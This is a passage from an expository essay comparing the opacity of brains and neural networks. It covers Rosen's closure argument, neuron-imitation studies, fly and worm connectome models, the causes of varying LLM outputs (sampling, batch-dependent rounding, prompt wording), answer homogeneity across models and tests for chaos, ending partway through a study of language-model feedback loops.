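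Chemicals such as serotonin can also change what an entire circuit does. Young zebrafish alternate between hunting in a small area and roaming widely. In brain recordings described by Pessoa, sustained activity in a group of serotonin-producing neurons reliably predicted the hunting state. In a computer model of the motor cortex, changing only how strongly the neurons responded to their inputs made the same connections perform substantially different functions.

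Language models share some of this context dependence, since their attention patterns change with the prompt. This is one reason an attribution graph for one prompt may not apply to another.

Physicists normally start by fixing a system's state space, the set of all states it can be in. Pessoa makes the more radical suggestion, following the biologist Stuart Kauffman, that living systems keep changing theirs, because each step opens up possibilities that nobody could have listed before. In a laboratory cage, an animal that has learned to fear a light can only freeze, and researchers can chart how the freezing fades. In the wild it might also escape, depending on its history and surroundings. Pessoa does not ask readers to accept the idea in full, and considers it reasonable to reply that wild behaviour still falls into well-defined classes.

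A language model's state space, by contrast, is fixed, but this is little help in predicting the model's behavior, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Physics arguably gives the atoms of an animal and its surroundings a fixed state space too, though different larger-scale variables become useful for describing the animal over time. On this reading, Pessoa is claiming that no single coarse-graining of an organism works for long, which would make organisms harder to understand than networks with fixed weights.

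### Are organisms algorithms?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues make the stronger claim that no algorithm can completely capture what an organism does. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already specified the possible inputs, actions and goals. An organism lives in a "large world" of ambiguous cues and has to work out which of them matter before it has a well-defined problem to solve. An algorithm that searched for the relevant features would need a list of features to search, and choosing that list would be another problem of relevance, and so on without end.

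According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own, the most basic of which is to stay alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself. Here they draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that organisms are "closed to efficient causation". An organism takes in food and energy from outside, but produces for itself the enzymes and other machinery that put them to use. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's scheme as three equations:

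B = f(A)  (metabolism)

f = Φ(B)  (repair)

Φ = B(f)  (replication)

A is the incoming food and energy, f is the metabolic machinery, and B is the resulting network of reactions. Φ rebuilds the machinery. Something must also rebuild Φ, and Rosen avoided an endless series of functions by having B do this, which closes the circle. He concluded that no algorithm can completely model such a system, and he reserved the word "complex" for systems that contain such a circle. By that definition, a trained network is simple, however large and opaque, because it does not build its own weights or hardware.

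In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (2010), Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues consider closure uncontroversial, but report that Rosen's conclusion about simulation has led to much argument. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) objects that closure does not follow from Rosen's construction and treats it as a postulate about living things.

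Mossio and colleagues reply to Rosen directly by showing that a computer can handle the circle. They use the lambda calculus, a formal language in which the same expression can be a function, an input or a result. It contains an operator Y that produces, for any expression M, something that M leaves unchanged:

YM = M(YM)

Let G be the expression that applies its input to itself. Then f = YG satisfies f = f(f), which is a condensed form of Rosen's circle. The lambda calculus can express exactly the functions that an ordinary computer can compute, so circularity alone doesn't make a system uncomputable.

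This solution proves only that a computable circle exists. Its computation never halts, and the solution does not represent the chemistry of a real cell. Mossio and colleagues accept that no computer produces its own processor by running, so a program can simulate the circle without having the same causal structure. They add that life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic dynamics that step-by-step simulations do not follow accurately.

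Other replies to Rosen appeal to time. His equations hold simultaneously, but a cell makes new enzymes with the enzymes it made earlier. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument assumes living systems do not depend on time or material. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, argue that time unwinds self-referential loops into spirals, as when an egg becomes an adult that produces a new egg.

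In *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) model a self-maintaining system as a set of communicating automata that count how often each catalyst has worked. They call life "hypercomputational", meaning that it does things an ordinary computer cannot compute. But an ordinary computer can run any finite set of such counters by updating them in turn, so their model seems to support the opposite conclusion.

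The argument about relevance does not depend on Rosen's equations. Its weakest premise is that algorithms can only handle problems that someone has coded in advance. Engineers choose a language model's data and loss function but not the features it will use, so interpretability researchers have to search for them. Jaeger and colleagues answer that the framing still comes from outside, even if only indirectly. Yet they also describe a bacterium's responses as habits that evolved through trial and error, so the bacterium did not work out for itself what is relevant either.

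They also accept that algorithms can approximate parts of what organisms do. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper mainly about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out that a weather model that correctly forecasts a storm is not a storm. That distinction may matter for whether a machine can be alive or conscious, but it matters much less for predicting or understanding a storm, where a good simulation may be enough.

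### The cost of imitating one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a single brain cell by finding how large a network has to be to imitate it. They used a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, rather than a living cell. They sent random patterns of signals to the simulated neuron's synapses and trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire.

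Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each stretch of recent input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels, scoring 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. One hidden unit was enough for a textbook neuron that only adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold.

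The team also removed the pyramidal cell's NMDA receptors, which make the effect of one input depend on activity at neighbouring synapses. A network with a single hidden layer could then imitate the cell, so these receptors seem to account for most of the difficulty of imitating it.

The experiment measured how large a network of one particular kind had to be to imitate a simulated neuron. It did not show that a neuron is a deep network, as people sometimes summarise the result. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same cell about equally well with a different design, whose internal memories fade slowly, as a neuron's do.

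| Imitating network | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, seven layers | About 9.2 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,000 |

The computational resources needed to model the same cell fell more than a thousandfold. The figures also depend on other modeling choices. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network came close to its best performance with only four layers. That study's four-layer network had 31 million parameters, mainly because it used finer time steps.

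These numbers are therefore upper limits on the complexity of the cell's behaviour, and they fall as people find better models of it. The cell still does far more than add up its inputs, since Spieler and colleagues' design needed 10 to 20 memory units and strongly nonlinear combinations of inputs. But the seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied, so much of the biophysical detail was unnecessary for predicting when the cell would fire.

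### From wiring diagrams to behaviour

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Decades later, researchers still could not predict the worm's behaviour from it. The diagram shows where neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or, in most cases, whether they excite or inhibit. It also leaves out chemical signals that travel between cells without a synapse.

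In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the worm's anatomy, partly because some bypassed the synapses.

A wiring diagram was more useful for the fruit fly, although its brain is far larger. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron followed the same simple rule:

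τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ its resting voltage, τ a time constant and g its current input. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, which changes g in each neuron it connects to. The size of the change is the number of synapses between the two neurons times a constant that is the same throughout the brain. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

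When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model also identified neurons involved in grooming the antennae.

This success is compatible with the disappointing results from the worm. Shiu and colleagues predicted responses along fairly direct routes from a strong sensory signal to a movement, and they had estimates of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They did not predict what a freely moving fly would do next. Their model also leaves out the chemicals that, as Pessoa stresses, can change what a circuit does.

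Later work has tried to supply the information that wiring diagrams lack. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and used gradient descent to set the unknown properties of its neurons so that it could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with findings from 26 earlier studies. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed that artificial networks with identical wiring can behave differently if the properties of their individual neurons differ. Recordings from a small fraction of the neurons were often enough to predict the activity of the rest.

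### Is opacity natural in brain-like systems?

Much of this work supplies information that researchers already have about artificial networks. A file of weights contains the strength and sign of every connection, and anyone who has it can copy the network and rerun it exactly. Neuroscientists cannot return a brain to an earlier state, and according to Pessoa, each volume that a brain scanner measures typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Full access does not guarantee understanding, as the microprocessor study showed. But researchers may fail to understand brains and networks for different reasons, because they also lack data about brains.

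Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, a University of Cape Town thesis, argues that opacity is an emergent feature of neural networks, just as many features of brains are emergent. Schoeman calls a property emergent if scientists lack a satisfying explanation of it and it is more than the sum of what the parts do. Networks meet both conditions, which Schoeman finds unsurprising because engineers based early networks on the brain. Uri Hasson and colleagues have also argued that brains and networks both generalise by interpolating among enormous numbers of examples.

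The condition that scientists lack an explanation is close to the definition of opacity, so it cannot explain where the opacity comes from. The condition about sums, like Havlík's definition of emergence, is easy to meet. Schoeman cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's view that few properties of any system are simple sums. The addition network is a counterexample to the general claim, since Nanda and colleagues explained it even though it spreads its computation over hundreds of artificial neurons.

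Schoeman's answer to an objection also suggests that the opacity of networks is not inherent and that better research could remove much of it. Hasson and colleagues call networks "glass boxes", which seem opaque only to people who insist on finding human-readable rules. Schoeman replies that a network that has found a real pattern has compressed the data, and that people should in principle be able to put that compression into words. For example, an observer of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, can say that one shape "eats" another instead of listing every cell.

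Other people draw the opposite lesson from biology. Evolution does not select for designs that people can understand, yet Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* describes many biological circuits that can be explained briefly. One is the feed-forward loop, in which protein X switches on the production of protein Y, and gene Z switches on only when both proteins are present. A map of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* with about 520 links contains 42 of these loops, while chance would produce about two.

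The loop's function follows from how Y accumulates. If Y is removed or diluted at a rate α and would eventually level off at Yₘ, it reaches the threshold K for switching on Z after a time

t = (1/α) ln[ Yₘ / (Yₘ − K) ]

If the threshold is half of Yₘ and Y has a half-life of 30 minutes, the delay is 30 minutes. A shorter signal has no effect on Z, so the loop filters out brief disturbances.

Sceptics object that textbook examples come from circuits that researchers already understand, and that simple connections are easier to detect than tangled ones. Defenders reply that any half-explored system has unexplained parts, so these are weak evidence that no explanation is possible. The evidence becomes stronger as more people try hard to explain those parts and fail. Neither side has the random sample of biological circuits needed to determine how common understandable ones are.

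*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), by Nadav Kashtan and Alon, suggests that a system's legibility depends on the conditions under which it evolves. Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits with four inputs. When the goal stayed the same, the evolved circuits were usually tangled. In other runs, the goal alternated every 20 generations between two related tasks. Both tasks required the circuit to test whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on and do the same for the other two, but one combined the answers with "and" and the other with "or". These runs produced modular circuits, with a separate unit for each test.

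Wolfram's rule arrays, which he trained on one fixed task at a time, were also messy. A language model is an intermediate case, because its loss function never changes but its training text contains many different tasks that share subproblems. Nobody has established whether this variety favours modules as Kashtan and Alon's changing goals did.

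## Why the same prompt gives different answers

A chatbot often answers the same question differently a minute later, even though anyone with a network's weights can rerun the network exactly. Several of the causes lie in the software and hardware that run the network, not in its weights. Engineers can remove these causes one at a time and see how much variation is left.

### Random sampling

The most obvious cause is deliberate. The program draws each token at random, and the temperature controls how widely the draws vary. Entropy, − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures the uncertainty of a draw in bits. For the three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the entropy at temperature 1 is

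0.665 × 0.59 + 0.245 × 2.03 + 0.090 × 3.47 ≈ 1.20 bits

| Temperature | Probability of the top token | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 39% |

These differences build up over a text. If every token in a 20-token answer had the same odds, two runs would match completely about once in 200 attempts at temperature 0.5 and about once in 700,000 at temperature 1.

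The weights and logits are the same in every row of the table, so the rise from 0.64 to 1.47 bits comes from changing a setting. The draws normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so running the program again with the same seed will repeat them.

Repeated sampling provides some information about the network, because the effect of temperature depends on the logits. If three tokens have logits of 10, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability above 98 per cent even at temperature 2. If a model's answers vary a lot at a given temperature, the network has given several continuations similar scores.

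Variation in a model's answers has little to do with how hard the network is to understand. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, sampled five answers to each of 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, gave the same answer all five times on 95 per cent of the questions. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, did so on only 35 and 45 per cent. If variation were a sign of opacity, the largest model should have varied the most.

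Ku compared only the final letters, so the reasoning before them may have differed each time. The larger models also answered nearly all the questions correctly, so their answers could rarely differ between runs. But when they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong letter in all five runs.

### Rounding and server load

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but many commercial services still return different texts for the same prompt. The reason is that computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The result depends on the order:

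(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

The correct answer is 1008. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds about as coarsely as this example, and every logit depends on many such sums.

In September 2025, Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that processor timing does not explain why language models give different answers to the same prompt. Engineers have often blamed timing because a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores working at once. The cores might finish in a different order each time, which could change the order in which numbers are added. But when a GPU multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, it gave exactly the same result every time.

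The batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together, can change between runs of the same prompt. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the order of the additions used to compute one person's answer.

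In this account, the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same answers. But a user who cannot see the other requests cannot predict the server's output.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. The model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

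The team then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on the GPU, with versions that always add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the faster of two such versions, compared with 26 seconds normally.

This repair is a direct test of whether opacity caused the variation. The team made all 1,000 answers identical without changing any weights or learning how the network represents Feynman or why it scored "Queens" above "New York".

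#### Near-ties and long answers

A rounding error can change a greedy answer only if two tokens are almost tied for first place. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model running on one hardware set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another set-up, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, so the model chose "have" instead. Each answer then continued from its own text, and the two could become very different.

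The team ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

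AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points amounts to about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90 per cent of the same model's answers diverged somewhere, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. Most of the diverging texts evidently led to equally good results. Models that answered without long reasoning also varied much less on AIME'24, by about 2 points.

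When Yuan and colleagues switched to a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits, only 2.2 per cent of the MATH500 answers diverged. Because this format doubles the memory and time required, they designed a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4 per cent.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from this paper as an example of the timing explanation. The measurements are valid even if that explanation is wrong, because the researchers deliberately changed the batch size and hardware. Fixing the batch problem does not make different types of GPU produce the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels for the main operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on different GPU designs.

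### How rounding errors grow inside a network

Rounding errors start out extremely small, so something has to enlarge them before they can change a token. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed this growth through the layers of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made a tiny change to the numbers that represent the prompt and measured how much the network's last internal state changed, just before it calculates the logits. If x is the original input, v the direction of the change, ε its size and f the network up to that point, the amplification is

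D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

They found three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding erases it, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors in later layers swamp it. The output then changes far more than the network's underlying formula would imply, by about the same amount in every direction.
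- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors. With ε = 0.1, for example, the network responded more strongly in some directions than in others, as its formula predicts.

The team also increased ε in minute steps and divided the change in the output at each step by the size of the step. The median result was zero, but the mean ranged from about 260,000 to almost 9 million. Most steps left the output unchanged, and a few made it jump. Such large means can come from small jumps, because a jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives 10 million. The gap between the two highest logits hardly changed over these sweeps, so the jumps were unlikely to change the model's choice of token.

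Tiny numerical differences can change which token scores highest when the top two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues started with the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its internal representation until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. They then tested a grid of further changes, none larger than 10⁻⁸ in either direction. Between 15 and 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, and the map of top tokens broke up into about 800 separate patches.

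This shows how irregular the boundary between two tokens can be, but not how often a user would encounter it. The researchers constructed the tie, and the correct token for this prompt would normally have a clear lead. The changes to the input were also microscopic. Replacing one word in a prompt changes the input far more, so rounding is unlikely to explain the effect of that replacement. "Chaotic" here refers to rounding within one pass through the network, not to the feedback loop in which a model reads its own output.

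Islam and colleagues also showed how to separate the network's sensitivity from the rounding errors. At one input, they estimated an amplification above 900, although the network's formula allows at most about 615. When they averaged 100 passes with slightly different random noise, the estimate settled near 600, so the excess came from rounding errors. A more precise number format moves the chaotic regime to smaller changes but does not eliminate it.

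They suggest that such errors cause a significant share of the failures in systems where several AI agents work together, but they did not test this. The agents can also fail because of sampling, unclear instructions or plain mistakes.

### Wording

Even with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic, a model may answer differently when a user rephrases the question. This variation comes from the network itself, so it is more likely than variation from sampling or rounding to be a sign of opacity or complexity.

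In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. The typical effect was much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten formats over 53 tasks and several models. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

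#### The effect of scoring

Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. A common method ignores what the model writes and checks which option, such as A, B, C or D, the model gives the highest probability as the next token. A model that was about to write "The correct answer is B" may then get a wrong or meaningless score. Sclar and colleagues mainly used this type of method.

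*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models with 12 versions of each prompt. On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On a set of mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

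Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. They did not rescore the 2023 models, so the 76-point gap may also have had other causes. Their human markers also found some real sensitivity. The markers reached the same verdict for all 12 prompts on 73 per cent of the questions. On the other 27 per cent, some wordings produced right answers and others wrong ones. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 per cent.

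#### Stable averages and unstable answers

Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed about many individual pictures, and rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that one wording is rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54 per cent of the variability in results on individual questions came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular question. Knowing that a wording works well in general therefore does little to predict whether it will work on the next question.

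Training can reduce this sensitivity. In ordinary training on several wordings of a prompt, the wordings often push the same weight in opposite directions, and the pushes partly cancel. Sadrieh changed how the training program combines these pushes. In models where training adjusted all the weights, this nearly halved the variability on individual questions, with little loss of overall accuracy.

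Larger models are often less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Ku gave each of 1,037 questions to eight models in three ways: with no special instructions, with instructions to act as an expert and follow a set method, and with an order to reply with a single letter. For each of the six larger models, accuracy varied by at most 0.8 points across the three prompts. Shuffling the answer options changed whether these models were right on 0.5 to 6 per cent of questions, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for the two small models, whose overall accuracy barely changed. Some of those changes were probably due to sampling, since the small models often gave different answers to the same prompt.

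Two other studies fit this pattern. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about causes in nearly the same way under eight combinations of content and instructions, while a smaller Gemini model was clearly affected. *MemToC* (2026) tested small models that received information from a software tool. How often they followed the tool when it was wrong varied by 11 to 18 points across three wordings of the question. These studies cover only a few tasks, and a multiple-choice exam cannot reveal much sensitivity in a model that answers nearly every question correctly.

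#### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an internal cause in models with up to 4 billion weights. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning have internal states that differ by Δh at some layer. If the difference is small, the change in the log-probability of a given next token is at most about

‖∇ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖

where the first factor measures how strongly that log-probability responds to changes in the layer. An image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same class closer together in its middle layers. Liu and Chu found that in Llama-3.2-3B the distance between equivalent prompts instead grew from almost 0 to about 70 over the layers, so the upper limit on the change stayed high.

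A high limit allows a large change but does not cause one. The distance may also have increased partly because the numbers in a transformer tend to grow from layer to layer. The researchers therefore forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This is better evidence, but the result is hardly surprising, because the later layers then started from a smaller difference.

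Simple, transparent systems can also be sensitive to wording. A spam filter that counts suspicious words may block a message containing "free" but let it through if the sender writes "complimentary" instead. Anyone who reads the filter's word list can see why. A language model's response to a rephrased question is harder to explain because nobody has a comparable list, and the variation in its answers does not provide one.

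### How much the answers differ

Two texts can differ in nearly every word and still express the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are when there is no single right one. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They set the temperature to 1 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. In the three-token example, this rule would exclude the third token.

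Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, where 1 is the highest possible score. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

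In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They instead compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with clearly different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

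Nobody has yet collected a matching set of human answers. In the original study's best-known example, most models asked for a metaphor about time reply that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer models mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect how people write. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tested. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the answers more varied by the team's measures, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

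The disagreement about human creativity does not affect what these results imply about prediction. At temperature 1, nobody without the seed can predict the exact words of the next metaphor. But someone who has read the network's earlier answers can predict that it will mention a river, and be right about four times in five, without seeing the weights or understanding how the network works.

The exact words also become predictable once engineers fix the seed and the order of the additions, because the next run of a prompt will then produce the same output as the last. Engineers can trace and remove most of the variation between runs this way, but the network remains as opaque as before.

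## Tests for chaos in language models

A process that repeats exactly when rerun can still be hard to predict if it is chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Researchers have recently reported chaos in language models. A chaotic system that is neither opaque nor complex is a useful starting point for judging what these reports imply about opacity and complexity.

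### A chaotic system with a one-line rule

The logistic map turns a number between 0 and 1 into another such number:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

The 4 is one setting of a parameter, r. Many lower values of r make the sequence settle down or repeat, but at r = 4 it is chaotic. Two starts that differ by only 0.01 soon have little to do with each other:

| Step | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
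| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such differences grow. If f is the rule, a tiny difference at x is multiplied by the slope f′(x) in one step, and the exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of its size:

λ = lim (1/n) Σₖ ln |f′(xₖ)|

For almost every starting point of this map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a tiny difference doubles per step on average. Individual steps vary, though, and the first step in the table shrinks the difference from 0.01 to 0.0012 because the curve is nearly flat around ½.

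The map also has an exact solution. If x₀ = sin²θ, then x₁ = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

The starting value 0.51 corresponds to an angle of about 45.573°. Doubling that angle ten times gives 46,666.7°, which is the same direction as 226.7°. The squared sine of 226.7° is 0.53, as in the table.

The formula gives the thousandth value without computing the 999 before it, so the map is not computationally irreducible. But using the formula requires knowing the starting angle to about 300 decimal places, because a thousand doublings multiply any error by about 10³⁰¹. An observer who lacks that information cannot predict the value, even with a complete understanding of the rule and enough computing power.

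The map is also not a complex system, because it has only one variable and no interacting parts. If an observer starts it at random and records only whether each value is above or below ½, the record has the same statistics as fair coin tosses, whose statistical complexity is zero. Conversely, a long repeating pattern has high statistical complexity but is not chaotic. Some systems, such as the weather, are both chaotic and complex, but evidence for one property is not evidence for the other.

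### Telling chaos from noise

Anyone who knows the rule governing a system can test for chaos by comparing runs from two nearby starting points. Natural scientists often have only a record, such as the changing brightness of a star, and its irregularity may come from chaos or from noise. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) defines chaos as deterministic behavior with a positive, finite Lyapunov exponent, and therefore a finite entropy rate. Continuous noise has an infinite entropy rate because measuring it more finely always reveals more randomness.

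Scientists cannot measure with infinite precision, so they test for chaos indirectly. One test compares the measured data with surrogate data, an approach that *A General Metric for the Similarity of Both Stochastic and Deterministic System* traces to Theiler and colleagues. The surrogates share properties such as the mean and variance with the original data, but researchers generate them from a simpler, linear process. If some statistic of the original data falls well outside the range found in the surrogates, the simpler process probably did not produce the original data.

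Another is the 0–1 test, which Gottwald and Melbourne developed. It uses the measurements φ(n) to steer a point around a plane:

p(n + 1) = p(n) + φ(n) cos(cn)

q(n + 1) = q(n) + φ(n) sin(cn)

The test tracks an imaginary walker who turns by the same angle c before every step and takes the length of each step from the data. The walker stays within a limited area if the data are regular and drifts away as in a random walk if they are chaotic. The test yields a number K, which approaches 0 for regular data and 1 for chaotic data. Noise also makes the walker drift, so researchers have to rule it out first.

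Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2020), in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, combined these tools into an automatic procedure. The procedure compares the order patterns in the data, such as how often a rise follows a fall, with those in surrogate data. If the data do not look random, it filters out measurement noise, thins the data if the measurements are too close together in time, and applies the 0–1 test.

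The procedure correctly classified nearly all of the simulated and real systems whose nature was already known. It recognised chaos in all 100 clean recordings of the Lorenz equations, but in only 36 of 100 after the team added measurement noise with a standard deviation 40 per cent of the signal's. It also often misclassified one simple map driven by weak random noise as chaotic. The team then applied it to heartbeat recordings from 15 people, some healthy and some with heart disease. It classified 13 as random, two as periodic and none as chaotic, although earlier studies had described heart rhythms as chaotic.

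Better tests may not always show whether a system is chaotic. In *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues compared a chaotic map with a non-chaotic one given a small random push at each step. Differences grew at practically the same rate in both unless the observer could see details smaller than the pushes. They also criticised a claim that the jitter of a particle in a liquid revealed chaos among the molecules. The claim rested on about 150,000 measurements, but other physicists had estimated that ruling out one non-chaotic explanation would take at least 10³⁴. Cencini and colleagues therefore suggest calling a signal deterministic or random only over a stated range of scales.

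Toker and colleagues point out that researchers can be certain whether a system is chaotic only if it is a computer model without measurement noise, which they can rerun from nearly identical starting states. A language model meets this condition, but it is hard to decide what counts as its state, because a token can't be changed slightly.

### A model that reads its own averages

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided this difficulty by never choosing a token. Each token enters a network as a list of numbers called its embedding. Jones fed back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. If the model gave "it" 70 per cent and "there" 30 per cent, its next input would be 0.7 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "there". A few recent reasoning methods, such as Soft Thinking, use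 similar averages.

The prompt stayed fixed, and each average replaced the last, so the model had no record of its earlier output. In the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, the loop's state is a list of 896 numbers. As with the logistic map, a researcher can change these numbers by any amount, however small.

Jones varied the temperature and the steering strength, which is the amount of a fixed pattern that the program adds to the network's internal activity. The main pattern was the average difference between the model's activity on philosophical sentences and on mundane ones. Jones called a loop chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent exceeded 0.001 and it did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer.

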